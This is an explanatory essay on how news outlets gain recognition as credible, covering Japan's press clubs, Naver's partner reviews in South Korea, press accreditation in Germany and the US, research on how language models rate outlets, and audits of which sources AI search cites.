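The Democratic Party of Japan, which came to power in September 2009, believed that closed clubs favoured its rival, the Liberal Democratic Party. Its foreign minister, Okada Katsuya, let everyone ask questions at his first press conference, including freelancers, magazine writers and foreign reporters, and it ran about half an hour over time. The banking minister, Kamei Shizuka, wanted to do the same. Members of the club refused to share their press conference, so he held a second one for everyone else.

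Foreign news agencies such as Reuters and Bloomberg had gained basic access by the time the Liberal Democrats returned to power in late 2012. Officials then stopped telling freelancers about coming events. Prime Minister Abe Shinzo's opening statements often filled half of a press conference, and chosen reporters then asked questions they had submitted beforehand. Jimbo Tetsuo, a veteran freelancer, told McNeill that he had attended all of Abe's press conferences and never had the chance to ask a question.

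Reporters Without Borders ranked Japan 62nd of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026 and again cited the press clubs. According to State Media Monitor's summary of its findings, some clubs at courts, prosecutors' offices and the health ministry admit freelancers, but press conferences with ministers are often for members only. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae has met reporters unusually rarely since taking office in October 2025. Japan Press Weekly, which has ties to the opposition Communist Party, reports that only one journalist could ask a question at her press conference on the 2026 budget. He asked why she had so little contact with the press, and she replied that social media and other channels now offered more ways to inform people.

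The ranking is a poor measure of the clubs. *Japan Languishes at 62nd in Press Freedom Ranking* shows that Japan placed 12th in 2010, when most of the clubs were as closed as before, and fell sharply after Abe's return. Reporters Without Borders also blames political pressure and the secrecy law that took effect in 2014.

### The clubs' defence

Nihon Shinbun Kyokai argues that a single reporter can do little against a ministry that wants to hide something, while a group can demand answers. A permanent room in the ministry lets reporters publish official information quickly and accurately. Joint agreements to hold back news can save the life of a kidnapped child. The association also wants clubs, rather than ministries, to run press conferences, because officials could otherwise choose the time, place and questions.

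The guidelines address several of the critics' objections. They call for clubs to be "open entities", to try to include non-members in press conferences, and not to restrict their members' own reporting. But the association leaves admission to each club, and many clubs have not followed the guidelines.

The argument about collective pressure is the best of these, because governments do try to bypass reporters. In 2001 the governor of Nagano, Tanaka Yasuo, stopped funding the prefecture's three clubs and planned a press centre open to every journalist. The sixteen companies in the clubs warned that this would make it easier for officials to manipulate information. The companies were protecting a privilege, but they were right that a governor who owns the only press room can also close it. Takaichi's preference for social media also resembles what the association feared in 2006, when it wrote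 that public institutions were increasingly publishing information themselves.

This defence works only if a club uses its collective strength. Okumura Nobuyuki, a former news producer at TV Asahi, told McNeill that the club at the prime minister's office had never acted together against Abe's restrictions on questions.

### Stories from outside the clubs

If an AI system accepted a Japanese site as a news outlet only when its reporters belonged to a press club or could attend official press conferences, it would exclude *Shukan Bunshun*, the country's best-selling weekly magazine. In January 2016 it published bribery claims against the economy minister, Amari Akira, who resigned.

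The system would also have missed one of the largest abuse scandals in Japan's entertainment industry. Johnny Kitagawa, the founder of its most powerful talent agency, sexually abused hundreds of boys over six decades. In a libel case over reports in *Shukan Bunshun*, courts accepted the central allegations about twenty years before most of the press took them up. *Why we need a strong foreign press*, written for the Reuters Institute by Walter Sim, Tokyo correspondent of Singapore's *Straits Times*, recounts how the story broke. The BBC broadcast a documentary in March 2023, a former trainee spoke at the Foreign Correspondents' Club a month later, and NHK first reported the story the next day. Broadcasters' fear of losing the agency's pop stars contributed more to the silence than the clubs did, but a filter based on club membership would have preserved it.

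Sim also describes the case of Shiori Ito, a freelance journalist who said in 2017 that a man close to the political establishment had raped her. Domestic outlets mostly ignored her until she spoke to the foreign press. Japan later broadened its legal definition of rape.

Even information that club members gather sometimes appears first outside the clubs. Buchmeier writes that reporters at the big newspapers pass sensitive material to the weeklies when they can't print it themselves, then cover the scandal once a weekly has published it. An AI system that excluded the weekly would miss the story until the newspapers covered it.

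Weekly magazines outside the press clubs can also be unfair or timid. *Shukan Bunshun* led a campaign against Uemura Takashi, a former *Asahi* reporter who had written about women forced into Japanese military brothels. The magazine's editor admits that he holds back on the imperial family, partly because he fears violence from the far right. An AI system should check the weeklies' claims as carefully as any others.

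Club membership is still useful evidence that an outlet employs reporters and has an established publisher, which a fake local site could not easily imitate. Lack of membership is only weak evidence against an outlet. The non-profit Tansa, the only Japanese affiliate of the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), has spent about a decade on long investigations outside the mainstream press.

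### Five reports of one briefing

The second error is giving the wrong weight to several reports that agree. Suppose a ministry announces that a chemical leak has stopped, and five national papers report that it has. Before reading them, the system estimates a 20% chance that the leak has stopped.

Suppose also that a source of this kind says "it has stopped" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One report then multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4. If five reporters had each gone to the factory and reached their own conclusions, the system could multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, raising them from 1:4 to 256:1, a probability of 99.6%.

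If all five were instead repeating one briefing, their reports would appear together whenever the official made the claim. The official makes it 80% of the time if the leak has stopped and 20% of the time if it hasn't, so the five reports together multiply the odds that it has stopped by 4, bringing them to 1 to 1. A system that counted the reports separately would present an even chance as a near certainty.

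Real newspapers do some checking. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of catching a false claim and leaving it out. All five would then print a false claim 20% × 0.9⁵ = 11.8% of the time, and the factor would rise from 4 to about 6.8. The table also covers a case where a weekly has its own source inside the factory.

| Where the five reports come from | Factor | Probability that the leak has stopped |
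|---|---|---|
| Five separate investigations | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| One briefing, unchecked | 4 | 50% |
| One briefing, each paper with a 10% chance of catching a false claim | 6.8 | 63% |
| One briefing for four papers, separate source for a weekly | 16 | 80% |

In the last row, the weekly alone raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and the second, third and fourth newspapers add nothing. A system that dropped the weekly because it was not a club member, and then counted every newspaper, would make both errors.

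After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, reporters who covered it through the press clubs likewise wrote for two months that "partial" melting of the fuel was suspected, until the plant's operator confirmed three meltdowns. Many papers and channels agreed on the milder version, but they had not confirmed it independently. On the evening of 11 March, a physicist, Fujita Yuko, had suggested on Fuji TV that the reactors were melting down, and the channel never invited him back.

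Software that looks for copied text would often miss this kind of repetition, because each reporter writes up the shared notes in different words. Better clues are that the reports cite the same unnamed officials, give the same details, and appear within minutes of each other when an embargo ends. If the system cannot tell whether reports are independent, it should count them as one source. They are still good evidence that the ministry made the claim, so the system can safely write "the ministry says the leak has stopped".

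### Naver, Kakao and their committee

In South Korea, private companies decide which outlets most readers see. Many people read news on web portals, above all Naver, the country's leading search engine. Naver shows content partners' articles on its own pages and lists search partners' articles in its news results, with links to the outlets' sites. Admission as a partner directly affects an outlet's traffic, influence and advertising income, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Korea*.

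Naver and Kakao, which runs the portal Daum, set up a joint committee in 2015 to choose news partners and penalise those that broke the rules. Fifteen organisations, representing the media, users, academics and experts, each nominated two of its 30 members. Lee reports in *Naver and Kakao News Partnership* that the committee admitted one content partner, 26 search partners and five newsstand partners in the second half of 2019. Nine existing partners faced losing their contracts because of accumulated penalty points.

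Critics accused committee members of political bias, and the portals suspended the committee in May 2023. Members were also easy targets for lobbying because their identities were public. In late 2024 Kakao began admitting outlets on measurable criteria alone. This removes the reviewers' politics from the decision, but publishers can now use AI to produce articles in almost any quantity, so output is a less reliable measure of a newsroom than it once was.

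Park and Sang (2025) interviewed 15 experts about the old committee for *A Way Out or Another Hurdle* and concluded that it improved the quality of journalism but concentrated on punishing offences and did little for new or experimental outlets. They also consider such self-regulation fragile where platforms and politicians have a strong hold on it. The interviews record informed opinion and can't measure how much the articles improved.

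### The 2026 round

Naver announced a new committee of its own in May 2025. According to Asia Economy's *Naver Relaunches News Partnership Committee After Two Years*, Naver recruits the 11 people who write the rules, including political parties' nominees. For each round, it draws reviewers at random from a pool of 300 to 500 experts.

The rules followed in early 2026. According to Digital Today, measurable criteria such as an outlet's capacity to produce articles make up half the score, up from 20% under the old committee. Reviewers' judgements of quality make up the other half, and reviewers assess only outlets that have passed the first stage. A separate committee hears objections.

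Naver's pass marks were high, at 90 points for content partners and 80 for search partners. Quantity and quality were worth 50 points each, so a content partner needed at least 40 in both. Kim Yong-seok (2026), in *콘텐츠제휴 90점·검색제휴 80점…네이버 새 심사 기준에 언론계 "장벽만 높였다"*, reports that journalists objected to these marks and to the secrecy of the reviewers' names. Keeping the names secret protects reviewers from lobbying, but it also prevents applicants from checking them for conflicts of interest.

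In November 2026 the committee announced that none of the 607 outlets that had applied for a Naver news partnership had passed its review. *네이버, 뉴스 제휴 심사 607개사 신청⋯최종 통과 매체는 0곳* (Jeong Yu-rim, 2026) gives the figures for each stage of the review.

| | Content partners | Search partners |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 148 | 459 |
| Passed on quantity | 44 | 199 |
| Passed after 14 weeks of quality review | 0 | 0 |
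| Pass mark in 2026 | 90 | 80 |
| New pass mark | 85 | 75 |

The committee changed the rules within two weeks. It lowered both pass marks by five points and guaranteed a minimum number of new partners each year for three years, according to Edaily's *607곳 지원에 합격 ‘0곳’…네이버 뉴스제휴 문턱 낮춘다* (2026). Jeong Seung-won's *네이버 뉴스 제휴 문턱 낮춘다…내년 언론사 최소 2곳 선정* (2026) puts the minimum for 2027 at two outlets and says a larger share of applicants will be able to receive top scores. The 2026 rules must have capped that share, which may help explain why every applicant failed.

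Twenty-six outlets became search partners in half a year in 2019, but none did in 2026. These results mostly reflect the pass marks and the cap, not a collapse in Korean journalism. An AI system that treated absence from Naver as a sign of poor quality would mark down all 607 applicants, including the 243 that had shown they were working newsrooms of some size.

Existing partners don't have to score 90 points again, though a different group of reviewers checks every month whether they follow the rules. An outlet that joined in 2019 can therefore stay while an equally good newcomer fails, so the list, like Japan's clubs, favours those who joined early. Naver's reviewers do at least judge the outlets' work, and applicants can appeal.

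### Accreditation in Germany and the United States

Journalists also control press conferences in Germany, with much less secrecy. The Bundespressekonferenz, an association of correspondents who cover federal politics, has invited ministers and government spokespeople to answer questions since 1949. Spokespeople normally come three times a week, and a journalist chairs the session. Membership is open to full-time correspondents from large and small outlets, and foreign reporters can take part through their own association. The German case suggests that reporters can organise, as Nihon Shinbun Kyokai wants, without reserving the news for a few companies.

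Freeman argued in the 1990s that the United States had nothing like the press clubs at the source of official news, though a few large companies dominated its distribution. Some reporters there also had favoured access, and McNeill calls White House press events clubby. In February 2025 the White House took more control of access. It barred Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency still used the name "Gulf of Mexico", and it began choosing which reporters follow the president at close quarters, a choice the correspondents' association had previously made.

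In October 2025 most large news organisations, including *The New York Times*, Reuters and Fox News, gave up their Pentagon press badges rather than accept new restrictions on reporting. One America News, which NewsGuard rates as unreliable, accepted them. A system that had used Pentagon badges that month to decide which American outlets were genuine would have kept One America News and dropped Reuters.

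## Language models as judges of news outlets

Naver's reviewers spent 14 weeks on 243 outlets, and NewsGuard's journalists have covered few newsrooms outside rich democracies. An LLM can rate any outlet in seconds for almost nothing, so an operator with no rating for a newspaper in Lagos or Dhaka may be tempted to use an LLM's. A chatbot's model prior, formed in training, can affect its answers even if nobody asks it to rate outlets. Researchers measure this prior by having models rate outlets and comparing the results with people's ratings.

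### Rating an outlet from its address

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave each model only a site's address, such as reuters.com. They asked it to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, or to answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. Without opening the site or checking any stories, GPT-4o gave Reuters 1.0 and described it as a well-established organisation known for accurate and unbiased reporting.

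An LLM learns by predicting the next words in large amounts of text. Writers often call Reuters a respected news agency and often mention the *National Enquirer*, an American supermarket tabloid, alongside gossip and lawsuits. When asked to rate an outlet, the model produces a number that fits such descriptions. The rating therefore depends on who has written about the outlet, and in which language. If most of the English text about Norland's *Harbour Daily* came from two foreign articles that called it "state-run", those articles would largely determine its rating, whatever its readers thought of its election counts.

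Yang and Menczer offer this account as a hypothesis, based on the models' explanations. Other evidence fits it. *State media control influences large language models* reports that adding scripted news to a model's training changed its answers about China. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, four models rated world leaders, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, rated France's Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping. The company has reported that 46% of the web documents in its training data were in English. The model's ratings of Xi rose when it was asked in Chinese, and they were higher than those of the three Western models, so the developer's country may matter too.

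How often people mention an outlet explains much less about how models rank it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared there more often than CNN or the BBC, yet the models ranked Fox News low and the other two high. The content of the passages may have mattered more, but the search only counted them.

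A model can also confuse one organisation with another. Five of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Newspapers are easy to confuse in the same way because many share a name. A serious English-language paper in Dhaka and a British tabloid are both called the *Daily Star*.

### Nine models and 7,523 sites

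Yang and Menczer first posted their study in 2023 and by February 2025 had expanded it to nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The benchmark was a list by Lin and colleagues that combined six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The researchers removed inactive sites from the list, which left 7,523.

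Among models from the same company, larger ones returned −1 more often, mainly for sites with few visitors. Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41%, received ratings from all nine models. The researchers also checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that smaller models more often misidentified sites or rated sites they had failed to identify. Refusing to rate an unknown site is the better response, but the operator must still decide how to treat that site, as with the outlets that had no rating in Yang's citation data.

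Yang and Menczer compared raters using rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.79 between pairs of models and 0.50 between models and human experts. At these levels, two models would put a randomly chosen pair of outlets in the same order about 80% of the time, and a model and the experts would do so about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

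Larger models were not consistently more accurate. The older GPT-3.5 also reached 0.50, and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, reached only 0.45. Newer models reason much better, but this result is a reason not to assume their ratings of outlets have improved as much.

The ratings also shifted when the researchers told a model which party it supported. For 2,683 sites with a known American audience, they subtracted the experts' rating from the model's, because the experts themselves rated left-leaning sites higher on average. After this adjustment, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites when given no political identity. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when told to answer as a Republican, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when told to answer as a Democrat. The models matched the experts more closely when told to answer as political independents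 than when given a party or no identity.

One sentence in a prompt was enough to change which newspapers a model rated as credible. A chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could change its ratings in the same way without anyone intending it, though the study did not test this.

### Which words go with a verdict

An AI search tool usually has some text from a site as well as its address. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six LLMs with expert ratings of 2,286 news sites. The models often matched the experts but may have relied on word associations instead of applying standards to evidence. One of the researchers explained in Scientific American that 50 people also rated news sources and justified their ratings in one part of the study.

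An earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), describes the word cues in detail for three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B. The models received homepage text, mostly headlines and short descriptions, from 2,302 English-language sites that NewsGuard had rated, and labeled each site reliable or unreliable. They also listed keywords that summed up their reasons and the words from the page that had determined the label.

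The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. They did worse on the sites it considers reliable. GPT-4o mini rejected a third of these, so a search tool that used it as a filter would have excluded many real newsrooms. Part of the disagreement may arise because NewsGuard gives points for correcting errors and disclosing ownership, which a homepage seldom shows.

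Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 977 of the same sites. The models' ratings matched its own for more than 90% of the high- and low-credibility sites, but GPT-4o mini classified 75% of the medium-credibility sites as unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. Operators mainly need help with this middle group, where the three models differed most, because a hoax site or a national news agency is easy to judge.

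The keywords for reliable sites included "local news", "factual reporting", "neutral language", "neutral tone" and "objectivity", while those for unreliable sites included "sensationalism", "conspiracy", "bias" and "partisan". The models also picked words such as "trump", "biden", "deep state" and "natural cures" from unreliable homepages. The word "politics" appeared for both groups, so the topic alone did not determine a site's rating. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models rejected right-leaning ones much more often than others.

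A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and nobody removed the words from the pages to see whether the verdicts changed. If the cues do affect verdicts as the lists suggest, models would favour campaign sites that pose as local news, such as the *Alaska Navigator*, and give lower ratings to serious but partisan dailies in Athens.

### The same story under another name

The ratings a model gives news outlets may not match how it chooses between articles. Khan and colleagues therefore gave models two versions of the same story, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They swapped the names and the order, so a model that judged only the text would have chosen each outlet about half the time. They tested twelve LLMs from six providers, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral Nemo and Alibaba's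 Qwen2.5 7B.

The larger models had strong preferences among news outlets and ranked them similarly, while the smallest models had weak preferences. A model's ranking of outlets when asked directly was sometimes a poor predictor of its choices between stories, so an operator who wants to know how a system treats sources has to test it on the task it performs.

The team repeated the experiment with real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, an American site that collects a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about each event. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Part of what earlier studies described as a model's political bias may therefore be a preference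 for certain outlets' names.

Names also have to be in a form the model recognises. GPT-4.1 Nano chose stories labelled "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time, but only 53% of the time when the label was the same organisation's account name on X. A reporter who publishes mainly through a social media account could therefore lose the benefit of a good reputation.

For *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of identical articles on subjects such as a rail project and a telescope, changing only the masthead among eight British and American titles. They then measured how strongly each of seven vision-language models (LLMs that also read images) leaned towards "yes" when asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model with detailed results, the lean was equivalent to a 99.8% chance of "yes" with the *New York Times* masthead and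 about 1% with the *National Enquirer*'s. Its ranking of the eight titles had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though with so few titles the true figure could be much lower.

The researchers also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. The badly sourced version still scored about 83% for "yes" under a respected masthead, while the well-sourced version scored about 27% under a low-rated one. Overall, the masthead affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. The same model could detect the difference in sourcing, since it answered from the text and ignored the masthead when asked only whether the article cited specific sources.

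The wording of the main question weakens the conclusion, because someone who asks whether a *source* is credible is asking about the outlet, and the masthead is a fair part of the answer. The effect also varied by model, with the masthead outweighing the sourcing in five of the seven. Still, anyone can copy a masthead, and pro-Russian sites had already circulated a video imitating *Le Point*. Such a video would easily fool a model that gives the logo more weight than the text.

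Telling a model what to base its judgement on may reduce its preference for certain news outlets more than only telling it what to avoid. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Liao and Cao told theirs to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which reduced the advantage from the outlet's name by 89%. The models and tasks were different, so the wording may not be the reason. But an effect of wording would fit another result from Khan and colleagues, who had models choose between sellers on Amazon. When told to put price first, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

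Naming an author's nationality can affect a model's judgment much as naming a news outlet can. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had four LLMs rate how far they agreed with short texts, presented either with no author or as the work of "a person from China". Agreement fell in all four models when the text was attributed to a Chinese person. The drop was largest in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6% overall and about 24% for texts on politics and international relations. The experiment concerned people, so the figures may not hold for newspapers. If the effect did carry over, models would mark down Caixin's investigations for coming from China, along with the propaganda in *China Daily*.

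### German outlets

Most of these tests used English-language sites. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared 27 American outlets with 20 German ones. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, which newer models have also overtaken. They asked each model to rate all 47 outlets for political leaning and credibility, on both an expert's scale and a survey's, in English and German, with two wordings and ten repetitions, for a total of 7,520 prompts per model and 22,560 overall.

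The researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check as the expert benchmark. For public opinion, they used American surveys that divide respondents into Democrats, independents and Republicans, and a German survey, Medienkompass, that divides them into seven groups by ideology and attitude to the mainstream media. The table shows the rank correlations for credibility.

| Model | US outlets: experts | US outlets: public | German outlets: experts | German outlets: public |
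|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The models' ratings were much closer to the experts' than to the public's. Among Americans, they were closest to Democrats' views (0.36 to 0.44) and had no positive relationship with Republicans' views. The public and expert comparisons used separate prompts with different scales, and the difference in scales may explain some of the gap.

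Agreement between the language models and Media Bias/Fact Check was slightly higher for German outlets than for American ones, even though the rating site is American and the models had learned mostly from English text. The choice of outlets may explain this. Wenzel Neves and colleagues could use only the 20 of the 40 outlets in the German survey that the site had rated, and an American site is likely to rate the German titles that foreigners have heard of.

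GPT-OSS gave usable answers to 89.0% of German prompts and 93.6% of English ones, and its credibility ratings were slightly less accurate in German. The other two models showed no significant difference in accuracy between the languages. The researchers warn that Media Bias/Fact Check's left-right scale, designed for the American two-party system, may misplace outlets in a country with many parties.

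### Bangladesh

*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) applied the method to a country that American raters have mostly neglected. Prama and Islam took the 20 highest-ranked Bangladeshi outlets from an international ranking of media sites and gave each outlet's address to nine LLMs in English prompts. They used three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), three versions of Gemini 1.5 and three Llama models (two sizes of 3.1 and one of 3.3), all of which have newer successors. Each model rated each outlet's credibility from 0 to 1 and labelled its politics as Awami League, Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) or independent.

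The models' ratings correlated on average at 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with human ratings. Prama and Islam also conclude that six of the nine models favoured the Awami League, which they describe as left-leaning, and that models rated Awami League outlets about 1.5 times as credible as BNP outlets. These figures closely resemble those of Yang and Menczer. Whether the figures from Bangladesh prove that the models misjudge its press depends on the human ratings.

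The raters were 32 people from journalism and media studies who filled in an online form. The study calls them experts, but one of its diagrams describes them as students, and most were between 18 and 29. Their scores look odd. *The Financial Express* and *Dainik Amader Shomoy* each averaged 1.0, which means everyone who rated them gave them the highest mark. That is likely only if very few people rated them, which could have happened because the study left out raters who did not know an outlet. *Naya Diganta* scored 0.96, well above *The Daily Star* at 0.75, so a model that preferred *The Daily Star* to *Naya Diganta* would lose marks.

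By majority vote, the raters called 19 of the 20 outlets independent. They include *Daily Sangram* and *Naya Diganta*, which both have ties to Jamaat-e-Islami, Bangladesh's main Islamist party. Bangladeshis widely regard *Daily Sangram* as the party's mouthpiece. Mir Quasem Ali, a Jamaat leader whom the state executed in 2016 for war crimes, chaired the media company behind *Naya Diganta*. The form had no label for a third political party, so a rater who knew of these ties had to choose between "independent" and the name of a different party.

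The raters also called *Amar Desh* independent, although its editor, Mahmudur Rahman, had been an adviser in a BNP-led government and the Awami League government shut down its press in 2013. The only outlet they assigned to the Awami League was *Prothom Alo*, a leading daily. In 2023, the party's leader, Sheikh Hasina, told parliament that *Prothom Alo* was an enemy of the Awami League.

These labels favor a model that calls every outlet independent, which requires no knowledge of the outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash did this and had the lowest error rate in the study, 10%. According to the study's own table, the rate should have been 5%, since only *Prothom Alo* would be misclassified. Linking *Daily Sangram* to the BNP, Jamaat's partner in government from 2001 to 2006, would have been closer to the truth than calling it independent, but would have counted as an error.

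The finding about the Awami League has the same weakness. The human raters labeled one outlet as Awami League and none as BNP, so the credibility comparison has to rely on the models' own labels. For every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash, those labels disagreed with the raters' in 40 to 80% of cases.

With only 20 outlets, the usual 95% range for a single model's correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.01 to 0.74, or from almost no relationship to a close one. The study reports that every correlation was significant at the 0.001 level, but with 20 outlets that would require a correlation of about 0.68. A poor benchmark also limits how high the correlation can go. If the raters' scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the outlets' true quality, a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of only 0.6 with the raters'.

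Some of the disagreement may also come from timing. The list of outlets dates from 17 December 2024, four months after an uprising drove Sheikh Hasina from power. The raters answered when papers were free to criticise her party, while the models had learned mainly from text written when she governed.

The study is still useful because it shows that models from three companies rank Bangladeshi papers in much the same order, and that larger ones often decline to rate outlets they lack information about. It can't show whether the order is right. A sounder benchmark would use working editors and fact-checkers of different ages and politics, add Jamaat and other parties to the form, and count the false stories each paper published in a given month. Prama and Islam propose prompts in Bangla and a wider range of respondents as next steps.

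### Accuracy or imitation

Nearly all the benchmarks outside Bangladesh come from American rating organisations. When a model's ratings match theirs, it may have assessed the outlets well, or it may be repeating ratings from its training data.

There is direct evidence that models have come across the rating sites. GPT-OSS named AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of the explanations that Wenzel Neves and colleagues collected, and Llama did so a few times. Mixtral never did, but a model can use a source without naming it. The researchers conclude that two of the three models had seen the expert ratings. This goes slightly too far, because a model can name a rating site without having learned its rating of a particular newspaper.

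Language models agree with one another more than with people, at 0.79 against 0.50 in the large study and 0.72 against 0.45 in Bangladesh. If the models had judged the outlets independently, their errors would probably differ. Similar errors suggest that they learned from many of the same web pages. An operator who asked nine models and took the majority view would therefore learn much less than from nine independent judgements.

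The choice of benchmark may also matter. Agreement was 0.80 or more with Media Bias/Fact Check alone, whose reviews are free to read online, and 0.50 with the combined list, which includes ratings that NewsGuard sells. Models that repeat reviews from their training data would produce such a gap. But the first figure comes from 47 mostly well-known outlets and is based on averages over many prompts, and either of these could also explain the higher agreement.

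The best reply is that a copied rating can be correct. Lin and colleagues found that separate sets of human ratings largely agree, so a model that has absorbed them has a better basis than one editor's opinion. Models and raters may also agree without either copying the other, because both have learned from the same public record of court judgments, retracted stories and fact-checks. The large study offers some support. It found no clear link between a site's popularity and how well the models' ratings matched the experts', although fewer people have probably reviewed the obscure sites. The support is weak because the models declined to rate many obscure sites and may have answered mainly where reviews existed.

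Germany provides a better test, at least for political leaning. All seven groups in the German survey, including people who reject the mainstream media, put the outlets in nearly the same left-to-right order as the models did, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. These Germans were not copying an American website, so the models' order doesn't just reflect an American view of the outlets. A rank correlation compares only the order, so the survey doesn't show where the centre lies. It doesn't help with credibility either, because the groups disagreed with one another and popular trust is a poor measure of accuracy.

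This reply works for outlets that human raters have already covered, where an operator least needs a model. Agreement with raters about American and German newspapers is weak evidence that a model can judge the unrated news sites from Kenya, Nigeria and India that English-speaking Twitter users share. If a model has learned mainly to repeat published verdicts, it will have few to repeat for these sites and will rely on what foreigners have written or on cues such as a neutral tone.

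A model that imitated the raters would also copy their weaknesses. NewsGuard passes *China Daily* on false content partly because nobody can publish the evidence against it, and a model trained on the score would learn the same leniency. Such a model could also be manipulated. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could set up fake review sites to influence what future models learn about a news outlet, which would cost far less than improving the outlet.

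Researchers could separate accuracy from imitation by testing models where they have no existing rating to copy. They could have a model rate sites that NewsGuard has not yet reviewed, then compare its ratings with those NewsGuard later publishes. They could use outlets that changed quickly, such as South Korea's KBS, and check whether the model's rating reflects the change or the outlet's old reputation. Or they could remove a newspaper's name from a month of its articles, have the model judge them, and compare its verdict with the errors that local fact-checkers find in the same articles. This last test is the most expensive, but it is the only one that doesn't rely on someone else's rating of the outlet.

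## Which outlets AI search cites in different countries

A model's rating of an outlet matters little if the search step never finds the outlet's articles. Researchers audit live AI search products to learn which outlets reach users. They submit a fixed set of questions or collect questions from real users, then record the links in the answers.

### Questions in one language, sources in another

In the week before Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024, Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about the vote in English, German, Swedish, Traditional Chinese (the script used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (the script used in mainland China). *The Dark Side of LLM-Powered Chatbots* (Kuai, Brantner and colleagues, 2024) lists the four questions: a general request about the election, the candidates' views on relations with China, the best candidate to vote for, and who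 led the polls. The researchers asked all the questions from one Swedish city, so location could not explain differences between languages.

Copilot relied on British and American media, including *The Economist* and the BBC, in every language tested, according to Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025). Almost half of its 200 answers contained a factual error. Answers in Traditional Chinese, the script most Taiwanese voters read, contained errors most often. In Simplified Chinese, Copilot made fewer errors but dodged or refused more questions. None of the questions were asked from Taiwan, so the audit can't show what a voter in Taipei would have seen.

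A larger and newer test found a similar pull towards English. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, written from each day's articles on six BBC services over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots answered 89–91% correctly in English, Arabic, Russian, Turkish and French (from the BBC's African service), but only 79% in Hindi.

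For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia (3.1% of citations) more than any other site, ahead of *Hindustan Times* (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%). For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, while RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2%.

One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%. The test counted their answers as errors because they did not match the article, though both figures may be right under different definitions of a sailor. Part of the Hindi gap therefore reflects disagreement between sources. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which chatbots handled worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same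 topic narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Some English-language sources are Indian, such as *Hindustan Times* and India Today's website, which many people in Delhi read. The figures for Hindi show that chatbots neglected Hindi newsrooms, but not necessarily Indian newsrooms as a whole.

Google's AI summaries show a related pattern for health. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) compared the sources cited for identical health questions asked in English and in the main local language in Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea. People who asked in English were less likely to get local institutions as sources, wherever they were. The pattern may be different for news, which varies more by country than medical facts do.

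### How concentrated the citations are

Yang's data come from users who asked their own questions on a public test site between March and May 2025, received two AI answers side by side, and could vote for the better one. Only 9% of the links went to news outlets, probably because most questions were about other things. The share rises for questions about news. fög (2025), a media research centre at the University of Zurich, cites an analysis by the software company Muck Rack in which news outlets made up almost half of the sources for such questions, and governments, campaign groups and companies together made up about a third.

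Models from the same company cited similar outlets, while the three companies differed considerably.

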